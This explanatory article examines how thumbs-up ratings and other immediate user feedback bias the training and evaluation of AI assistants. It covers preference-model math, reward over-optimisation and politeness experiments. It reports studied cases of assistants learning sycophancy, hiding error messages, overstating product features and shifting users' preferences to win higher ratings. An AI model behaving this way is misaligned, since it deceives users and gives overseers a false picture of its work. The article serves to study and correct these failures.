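# Immediate user ratings as a biased signal for training and evaluating AI assistants

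## How user ratings are collected and used

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. One way companies find out whether an assistant's answers are good is to ask its users. They mostly ask during the session, for example with a thumbs-up button under the answer or a one-question survey. An *immediate self-report* is a rating that a user gives during a conversation or right after it. A *durable outcome* is the conversation's effect on that person as measured later, such as better health, something learned, a decision or a relationship. The two can differ, because a user may rate an answer highly out of politeness, to say what they think the asker wants to hear, or out of relief that fades within hours. Companies use these ratings both to train assistants and to evaluate them, so a consistent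 bias in the ratings can end up in the product.

### Forms of immediate self-report

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected user feedback, most often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After the click, many products showed a short menu of reasons and a comment box. The menus always covered the quality of the answer, such as its relevance or tone, but only sometimes covered harm or bias.

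Users disagree about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay customers, some thought the thumbs referred to the text on the screen and others thought they referred to the whole feature, even when the screen showed a single generated item. Some customers who had a serious problem to report during the test saw the thumbs as only a vote and looked for another way to report it. The customers still mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and concluded that ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourage simple, frequent comments on performance.

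Companies may use the rated conversation as well as the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when a user gives a thumbs up or down, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training.

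Anthropic may use thumbs ratings for training, but it treats survey answers only as information about how the product is doing. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* describes this as a simple measure of satisfaction and rules out training on the responses.

A third form is the side-by-side choice, in which the user sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. ChatGPT has shown such pairs to ordinary users in the middle of their work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a pair he was shown in which the answers were very similar in content, which illustrates how noisy these choices can be. Arena, a public website for comparing models, also collects side-by-side choices and lets visitors declare a tie.

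Researchers sometimes measure change by taking one rating before the chat and another after it. If a person rates their mood 3 out of 10 at the start and 6 at the end, the researcher counts the difference as the effect of the chat. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, similarly had people rate their knowledge from 1 to 5, but collected both ratings after the conversation, so the "before" rating relied on memory.

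### Users and paid raters

Much of the human judgement in training comes from paid raters rather than users. A company or its contractor hires these raters to compare or score answers. According to Lambert, the developer and a data supplier agree on long written instructions with many corner cases, and the supplier delivers labelled comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000.

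Paid raters follow written instructions and have no stake in the answer, whereas users have a stake but rate without instructions. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that this makes hired experts a poor stand-in, since real users have goals and values that the instructions may miss. However, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, since people judging replies to their own words may reward agreement. Both users and paid raters rate an answer before seeing what results from it, and paid raters never find out. Chang and colleagues' participants fall between the two groups because they were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk but chose topics they wanted to know more about.

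### Ratings as a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to rate highly. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *preference model* (or reward model), which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score.

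The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, and the correction is larger in the second case.

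The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this answer over the others on offer, not that it is correct. Lambert makes the same point about the data, where the chosen answer is often incorrect but better than the alternative.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers commonly also penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

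Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not fit this method, which uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Each rating applies to a single answer. Pairing a thumbs-up from one conversation with a thumbs-down from another would compare answers to different questions.

Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million messages from Meta's assistant to estimate the chance that a message would receive a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Hearts are rare, so they raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. The same system's helpfulness model learned from experts' choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

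The yes-or-no classifier lacks a protection that paired comparisons provide. When someone compares two answers to the same question, the effects of the question and of the person's mood that day add equally to both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In single reactions, these effects remain. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in chats about bonding with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing, and that users often leave one to end a conversation on a warm note, so a heart partly reflects the occasion.

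A second solution trains the assistant directly on single verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only the label "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It compares the answer's score $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, a running baseline, where the paired method would use a rival answer. The penalty for each example is

$$\lambda_D\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\bigr)\ \text{if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\ \text{if undesirable}.$$

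Here $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty responds. Training raises desirable answers above the baseline and pushes undesirable ones below it. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on training from preferences, explains that developers can set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to compensate for a surplus of one kind of label.

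In practice, companies combine several sources of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. The main reward came from trained annotators choosing between pairs of answers. Separate classifiers predicted users' next actions, including whether they would leave a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found these user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end, it used only the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers, and only to select example answers for training.

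### Ratings as evidence

Companies also use these ratings to help decide what to release. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups rate and use them. OpenAI runs a small A/B test before launching a ChatGPT update and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Favourable results from such a test helped persuade the company to launch the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the update flattered users.

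Random assignment makes an A/B test good evidence that one version *causes* higher ratings than another. But ratings still don't measure benefit, and the test can't detect effects that appear after it ends. Nie and colleagues ran their tests for seven days each and counted how many people used the characters and how much. Politeness hardly affects how much people use a character, but a week of use is little evidence of whether the chats did anyone good.

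Companies can also estimate a new version's ratings before any user has seen it. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's assistant through their heart classifier, and the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. They propose using it to screen releases, but say that it mainly captures positive tone and needs to be used with other checks, including one for factual accuracy.

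Self-reports also support claims that an assistant helps people. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in workspace analytics* describes a questionnaire for organisations that buy ChatGPT. Employees estimate how many hours a week it saves them and rate their agreement with statements such as "ChatGPT has improved the quality of my work." All four statements for businesses describe an improvement. The employer then sees the totals on a page headed "Impact". The answers reflect months of use, so they are less hasty than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but nobody has timed the work or checked its quality.

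### How a verdict can lean

That wording is a small example of *demand characteristics*, which are cues in a study or survey that suggest which answer the asker hopes for and so influence people's answers. If a baker offers customers two loaves and introduces one as "our new recipe", they will probably say the new one tastes better.

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good or avoid offending others. For example, some patients tell their dentist that they floss every day when they don't. An employee who has just had expensive training in an AI tool may likewise prefer to say that it saves hours.

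The *politeness effect* is the tendency to give a more favourable rating when the one being rated is also the one asking. For example, a diner might tell the waiter that the meal was lovely, then tell a friend on the way home that the fish was dry. If people are similarly polite to software, an assistant that ends a chat with "Was this helpful?" may get more favourable ratings than it would if someone else asked.

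*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user when this is not warranted, like a shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat suits them. A user can sincerely give a sycophantic answer a thumbs-up because they enjoyed the compliment.

### Three questions in one click

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a mole that has changed shape, and it replies, kindly and clearly, that such changes are usually harmless. She presses thumbs-up because she likes the answer. She is the best judge of that, but she doesn't have the medical knowledge to tell whether the answer is correct. Whether it helps her depends on whether she now puts off seeing a doctor and on what the mole turns out to be. A blunt instruction to book an appointment might have served her better, even if she gave it a thumbs-down.

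Paid raters have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. The three questions are more likely to have the same answer when the user can check the result immediately. For example, a programmer in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, replied "Thanks, that fixed the build error", which both praises the answer and reports that it worked.

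OpenAI's stated goal is closer to helping users than to pleasing them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI writes that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is only indirect evidence of whether they did.

### Why developers want the signal, and what else they use

Developers know that ratings are imperfect and collect them anyway. Ratings cost the company almost nothing, whereas paid comparisons are expensive and take weeks to arrive. Popular assistants have so many users that they collect many ratings even though few users give them. In the programmers' chat tool, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. The ratings also come from people with real needs, who ask things that writers of test prompts would not have thought of. For this reason, Frik and colleagues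 describe user feedback as potentially more representative than the judgements of trained annotators. Ratings can also alert developers to failures, since in OpenAI's experience a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Approval is now one of several signals used in training, and Lambert describes three others. In Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choice replaces a person's in the preference data. AI graders can also score answers against a rubric, a list of requirements for that prompt. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward the model for a correct final answer or code that passes its tests, without relying on opinion.

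According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback still plays a central role, and most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term. Human feedback matters most for requests that have no answer key, such as how to word an apology or whether to take a job. For these requests, the user's long-term interest is also hardest to infer from a rating.

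## Why a flawed rating matters more once it is optimised

A small bias in user ratings gives a company a slightly wrong picture if it only reads them, but if it uses them to choose answers or train the assistant, it gets more of whatever raises ratings, whether or not that helps anyone. The damage depends on the kind of error in the ratings and on how strongly the company optimises for them.

### What goes into a rating

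A simple model treats a user's rating $R$ of an answer as a sum:

$$R = aB + bP + L + \varepsilon.$$

Here $B$ is how much the answer benefits the user, $P$ is how pleasant it is, $L$ is the extra credit the user gives out of politeness, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as a passing mood or a misclick. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how strongly benefit and pleasantness affect the rating.

Noise pushes some ratings up and others down, so it averages out. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the average of $n$ ratings is typically off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 0.1 for 100 ratings and 0.01 for 10,000. But if every user adds half a point out of politeness, the average is half a point too high however many users respond.

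If users raise every rating by the same amount out of politeness, they inflate an average rating such as "4.5 out of 5". The increase cancels out when two answers are compared, as does the effect of a rater's mood. Politeness therefore distorts training on such comparisons only if it raises some ratings more than others, for example because the assistant apologised warmly. The errors that matter most for training are those that raters share and that favour some answers over others.

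Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of noise by training small preference models on choices made by a large model, which stood in for people. In some runs they added enough randomness to flip about a third of 300,000 choices. More data still improved the results along the same kind of curve, though the curve fit the results slightly less well.

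Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an ideal preference model trained on unlimited comparisons. If raters on balance prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, this model scores agreement higher because it has learned their preferences correctly. "On balance" reflects how strong the preferences are as well as how common they are, so a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer agreement.

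### A worked example

Suppose $B$ and $P$ are independent standard normals. Each follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and neither predicts the other. Let

$$R = 0.4B + 0.8P + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 0.2. Pleasantness counts twice as much as benefit, and $R$ itself has average 0 and variance 1. The example leaves out politeness, since an equal bonus for every answer wouldn't change which one wins.

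If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest rating, its rating is about 1.77 on average. An answer with rating $r$ has an expected benefit of $0.4r$ and an expected pleasantness of $0.8r$, so the chosen answer has an expected benefit of 0.71 and an expected pleasantness of 1.41. Selecting by rating therefore raises expected benefit, but it raises expected pleasantness twice as much.

Whether the user gains depends on how much harm the pleasantness does. Suppose the durable outcome is $B - cP$, where $c$ is the harm per unit of pleasantness. Choosing the highest-rated of 16 responses then improves the expected outcome by about 0.28 if $c = 0.3$, leaves it unchanged if $c = 0.5$ and worsens it by about 0.28 if $c = 0.7$.

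Harm may also grow faster than pleasantness. A little encouragement is harmless, but telling someone that a hopeless business plan is brilliant could cost them their savings. Suppose the harm is $0.2P^2$. (The square also penalises very unpleasant answers, but those rarely win.) For an answer rated $r$, the expected value of $P^2$ is $0.64r^2 + 0.36$, compared with 1 for an average answer. The expected outcome relative to the average answer is therefore

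$$0.4r - 0.128\,(r^2 - 1).$$

| Rating of the chosen answer | Outcome if $c = 0.3$ | Outcome if $c = 0.7$ | Outcome if harm is $0.2P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.16 | −0.16 | +0.40 |
| 1.56 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
| 2.5 | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.33 |
| 3.4 | +0.54 | −0.54 | +0.01 |
| 4 | +0.64 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

If the harm per unit is constant, the outcome is $(0.4 - 0.8c)\,r$, which is linear in $r$. Harder selection then enlarges the gain or the loss but never turns one into the other. If $c = 0.7$, even the first step of selection makes the outcome worse, so a small trial that measured outcomes could detect the problem.

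When each extra point of rating adds more harm than the one before, selection helps at first and later hurts. Each point still adds 0.4 of benefit, and the added harm equals that benefit near a rating of 1.56, which takes about a dozen draws. Past about 3.4, which takes between 1,000 and 2,000 draws, the chosen answer is worse for the user than an average one. A small trial would not reveal this, because mild selection helps.

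### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers call this rise and fall reward over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it at OpenAI. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large preference model in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller preference models on its choices, selected answers by the smaller models' scores, and then checked those answers' gold scores.

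The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the starting model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This is the same kind of curve as in the growing-harm example. The team fitted it to samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

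Gao and colleagues also showed that random error alone can't explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would raise the gold score by less than expected but would never lower it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a preference model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

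Later work has found this pattern more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same family fits methods that train on preferences without a separate preference model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common conditions, which best-of-N sampling meets, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation increases. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer is often one the preference model overrates.

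The effect of optimisation also depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, harder selection brings diminishing returns. But if very large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring options become worse as their scores rise. In that case, by the paper's rough rule, even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking the top half of the options. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

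Aouad and colleagues worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their model it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting version. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ closely. Returns to data are small: 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A developer with few comparisons should also stop optimising earlier.

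These experiments treat the labels as correct, so they measure only how far a preference model departs from its raters. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not cover a second gap, between what raters choose and what they actually want. Better preference models narrow only the first gap, because they also copy the raters' shared mistakes more accurately.

Shapira and colleagues show how selection acts on those mistakes. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of an answer by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of answers that score no higher. With 16 draws, an answer that scores above 95% of the others becomes about seven times as likely, while an answer with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Sycophancy therefore increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the top scorers, even when they are rare overall.

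They tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of the questions, publicly available preference models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than correct ones. On those questions, sycophancy increased with the number of draws. On the rest, where correct answers scored higher, the same optimisation reduced sycophancy and made the answers more truthful.

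### Where shared errors come from

A user who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant's words influence this guess. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by saying that a television has a feature it lacks, and the buyer finds out only after it arrives. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising people's expectations as well as for serving them well. This is the argument for hindsight feedback, which asks for the rating after the person has seen a real or simulated outcome. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' ratings. They also list short-sightedness among the reasons that real feedback is easy to exploit.

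ChatGPT's users can rate an answer without having seen the web pages behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this partial observability and model the rater as judging what probably happened, given what is visible. In one of their examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software and can hide error messages. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A user who usually assumes the assistant skipped it will prefer the clean log to an honest error message, so training on those ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

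If the user is too suspicious of silence, the assistant can also learn to print long logs that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues proved that when the assistant with the best ratings isn't the best assistant, it must make people overrate its work more than the best one does, give up real value to make them underrate it less, or both. The proof assumes that a given course of events always looks the same to the user.

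More feedback may not solve this problem, because two different goals can produce the same ratings if they differ only in things the user can't see. Lang and colleagues gave the training process a correct model of what the user believes. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases, while standard training never did. To do this for real users, developers would first have to find out what each person assumes when nothing is visible.

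A system that maximises a user's ratings can raise them by changing the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He values the first one a system shows him at −100, but it persuades him, and he values each later one at +100. All his ratings are sincere, but they total +100 after three theories, so a system that maximises their sum will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

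Ratings at the end of a chat have a similar problem, because the chat has already influenced the person giving them. Relying on the person's original preferences doesn't reliably fix this. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original preference would keep pushing him towards it. A system that looks further ahead can take into account that clickbait pleases people now and disappoints them later, but it also has more time to benefit from changing someone's mind. The team compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. A later survey of users' opinions can therefore carry the same bias as an immediate one, while a blood test or an exam is less exposed to it.

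Users choose whether to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to do so. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of its users, but a dissatisfied user is ten times as likely to vote as a satisfied one. Only about 29% of the votes will be positive. If a new version satisfies 75% of users but its satisfied users vote twice as often as before, the positive share rises to about 38%. An A/B test based on thumbs data would therefore favour the worse version.

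In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this kind of bias on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the votes missed true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when it used rough outside information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that information, similar corrections still missed by 22 to 33 points. Such a correction also estimates only how satisfied all users would say they were, not whether their satisfaction was justified.

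### When a biased rating still helps

In the worked example, selecting by rating raised expected benefit by 0.71, even though pleasantness counted twice as much as benefit in the rating. A developer who discarded the rating would lose that gain. Developers can better judge the rating's value by comparing it with whatever else they could use, and by checking how much it improves when combined with a second signal.

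Suppose the developer can also measure pleasantness and subtracts half of its contribution from the rating, selecting by $R - 0.4P$. The best of 16 answers then has an expected benefit of about 0.98 and an expected pleasantness of 0.98. If each unit of pleasantness causes 0.7 units of harm, this partial correction changes the net outcome from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of about 0.29.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the score of answers that agree with a user's false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But the correction needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

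What users write can also be more useful than the ratings they click. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve flawed answers with and without feedback. For complaints taken from real conversations, a large model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A small model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

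The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks from these figures, because people who checked a sample often disagreed with the automatic judgement of whether an answer had dealt with the complaint. Agreement was much higher in a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, and feedback helped there too. In both tests the feedback was written text, which, unlike a thumbs-down, can explain what went wrong.

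A developer can also optimise less. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method that finds the point where more selection starts to lower true quality, and stops there. The method needs true scores for some of the answers as well as the preference model's scores, so someone still has to measure real outcomes.

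## Laboratory experiments on politeness and the wish to please

Experimenters can't measure the politeness term $L$ from a single rating, so they estimate it by having groups rate the same thing while varying who asks for the rating or what people hear about the thing beforehand. Any consistent difference between the groups' ratings must then come from who asked or what people expected.

### How far people go to oblige a researcher

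The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term "demand characteristics" after noticing how hard people try to be good participants. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), he describes looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. He gave a volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each requiring 224 additions, took away the volunteer's watch and said he would return eventually. Five and a half hours later, the volunteer was still adding and the experimenter gave up. In another version, people also worked for hours, even though they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. When Orne asked them about it afterwards, they supposed that the task had some important purpose, such as testing endurance.

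People this willing to help will also try to produce the result they think the researcher wants. They can guess what that is from rumours about the study, from the instructions or from the procedure itself. Orne pointed out that if people take the same test before and after a treatment, almost anyone can tell that the researcher expects the score to change. Someone who rates their mood before and after a chat with an assistant gets the same hint.

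To check for this, Orne proposed describing the procedure to people who don't go through it and asking how they would respond. If their guesses match the real results, the actual participants may also have been acting on a guess. He also recommended asking participants what they thought the study was about, but warned that those who had worked it out had a reason to hide it, since admitting it could make their data useless.

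### Rating a computer on its own screen

Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, illustrate the politeness effect with Ed Koch, the New York mayor who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most would tell him he was doing fine, while a newspaper pollster asking about him would hear less favorable and more varied opinions.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether the same happens when a computer asks. In their first study, 30 Stanford undergraduates worked one at a time with a text-only tutoring program. It presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the student marked how much they already knew about the subject. The researchers had said that the program would use these answers to choose further facts, but every student saw the same 20 in the same order.

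The students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The program told all of them that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and after each question it praised its own teaching with messages such as "this computer performed extremely well". The researchers included the praise to make clear which answer would be polite. They otherwise avoided anything that might make the machine seem human, so it had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I".

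The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "competent" and "friendly". Ten of them answered on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. The questions were the same in all three groups.

As Nass and colleagues had predicted, students who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than either of the other groups did. They averaged 5.6 on the study's overall index, compared with 4.5 for those who answered on a different computer. This gap of about one and a half standard deviations is very large by the standards of psychology. The same-computer group's ratings also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 per adjective, compared with 2.5 for the different-computer group.

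The second study repeated the design with 30 more people and a computer that spoke. Some heard the request for a rating in the same voice from the same computer, some heard a different voice from a different computer, and some answered on paper. The ratings followed the same pattern as in the first study. Reeves and Nass were struck that a voice made people no more polite than text had.

Reeves and Nass report that when they told participants about the prediction, all of them said confidently that they hadn't changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. They all used computers every day, and many wrote programs. Nobody had guessed that the study was about politeness. None said they had been thinking of the programmer's feelings, and those who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both.

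These denials make the finding more credible by Orne's check, because people who think that nobody would be polite to a computer are unlikely to have acted politely to confirm the researchers' theory. However, the denials can't show what caused the higher ratings. The students may have been sparing the machine's feelings, or they may have been reluctant to contradict a statement on the same screen where they had just read it. All three groups read the praise, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but the effect might disappear without the praise.

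The narrower spread suggests that politeness raised ratings more among people with a low opinion of the tutor than among people with a high one, since adding the same amount to every rating wouldn't change the spread. That would make it harder to tell good sessions from bad ones using the ratings.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the first study with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines. This time both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the spread of their ratings was about the same.

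Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study that small can therefore report a significant effect only when the difference it observes is very large, and that difference is likely to be an overestimate. Heyselaar's results, from a larger sample, are consistent with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but not with one as large as originally reported.

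Heyselaar attributes the result to novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for word processing and e-mail, so a machine that tutored and praised was new to them. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on either machine. The averages fit that idea, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group in the original study. But this is weak evidence, because the two studies tested students in different countries 30 years apart.

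Other researchers have tried similar experiments with newer devices.

| Device rated | Participants | Ratings on the device itself, compared with ratings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1990s | 20 in this comparison | Higher than on an identical computer |
| Desktop computer, 2022 | 132 | Same as on an identical computer |
| Life-sized animated character | 63 | Higher for competence than on a questionnaire in the same room, no difference on three other scales |
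| Smartphone | 108 | Same as on an identical phone, higher than on the participant's own phone |
| Humanoid robot | 107 | No support for the predicted advantage over another robot or a tablet |
| Amazon Echo speaker | 100 | Higher than on a separate computer |

In the smartphone experiment, people who felt closer to their own phone gave the other phone lower ratings. The researchers interpreted this as participants' loyalty to their own phones. Perhaps people are instead franker on a device they own. If so, politeness would inflate ratings less for an assistant that people use on their own phones.

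The Echo result is the clearest success for the theory since the 1990s. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, Schneider (2022) had German students answer questions from an Echo speaker. The speaker then asked them to rate it aloud on 12 adjectives, and afterwards they rated it on the same adjectives at a computer. They rated the speaker more favourably when it asked them itself. However, everyone gave the ratings in that order, so the drop may also reflect second thoughts, tiredness or the change from speaking to typing. Schneider also left out 31 students whose sessions had technical errors, although they had the most reason to rate the speaker badly.

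Half of the remaining students had never used a voice assistant, which fits Heyselaar's idea that people are polite mainly to unfamiliar technology. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, also supports this idea. Adults aged 18 to 29 showed no such effect, while older adults did, especially those aged 43 to 51. The Stanford students of the early 1990s are now roughly that age, so the effect may be specific to a generation that first encountered talking machines as adults.

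None of the devices in the table ran on a large language model. If human-like behaviour triggers politeness, people should be more polite to today's assistants, which write fluently in the first person and remember what the user said earlier. But these assistants are also becoming familiar, and if Heyselaar is right, that should make people less polite to them. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,530 American adults viewed a simulated language model. Participants aged 18 to 26 stood out for seeing it as less human-like, whether it used text or speech and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". The study did not test whether they were less polite when rating it.

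The theory is still influential, and a survey of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses it as a starting point for thinking about manners between people and language models. After these replications, a developer shouldn't assume that users inflate their ratings nearly as much as participants did in the first experiments, or that they don't inflate them at all.

### When the asker is a person

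The evidence is stronger when a person asks. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, in which people compared two devices, one of which the interviewer presented as their own work. Even when the devices were identical, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, the ratio rose to about five.

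People choosing between identical devices should split evenly. A ratio of 2.5 to 1 means about 71% chose the interviewer's device, and 5 to 1 means about 83% did. People still preferred the interviewer's device when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

This bias didn't cancel out in the comparison because only one of the devices received the bonus, so the wrong device won. The same could happen when a company's researcher interviews users about a new version of its assistant, since users may favour the new version to please the researcher. It is less likely when ChatGPT shows a user two unlabelled answers, because the user can't tell which one the company hopes will win.

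Dell and colleagues' participants may not have believed what they told the interviewer. They may have been polite to a guest or deferred to an educated stranger. The bias was much larger towards the foreign researcher, which suggests that the social distance between interviewer and participant matters. A company can largely avoid the problem by having someone with no connection to either version ask the question.

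### When people expect a caring machine

Expectations can change what people experience as well as what they report. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to the same AI companion for mental health. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the AI had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives.

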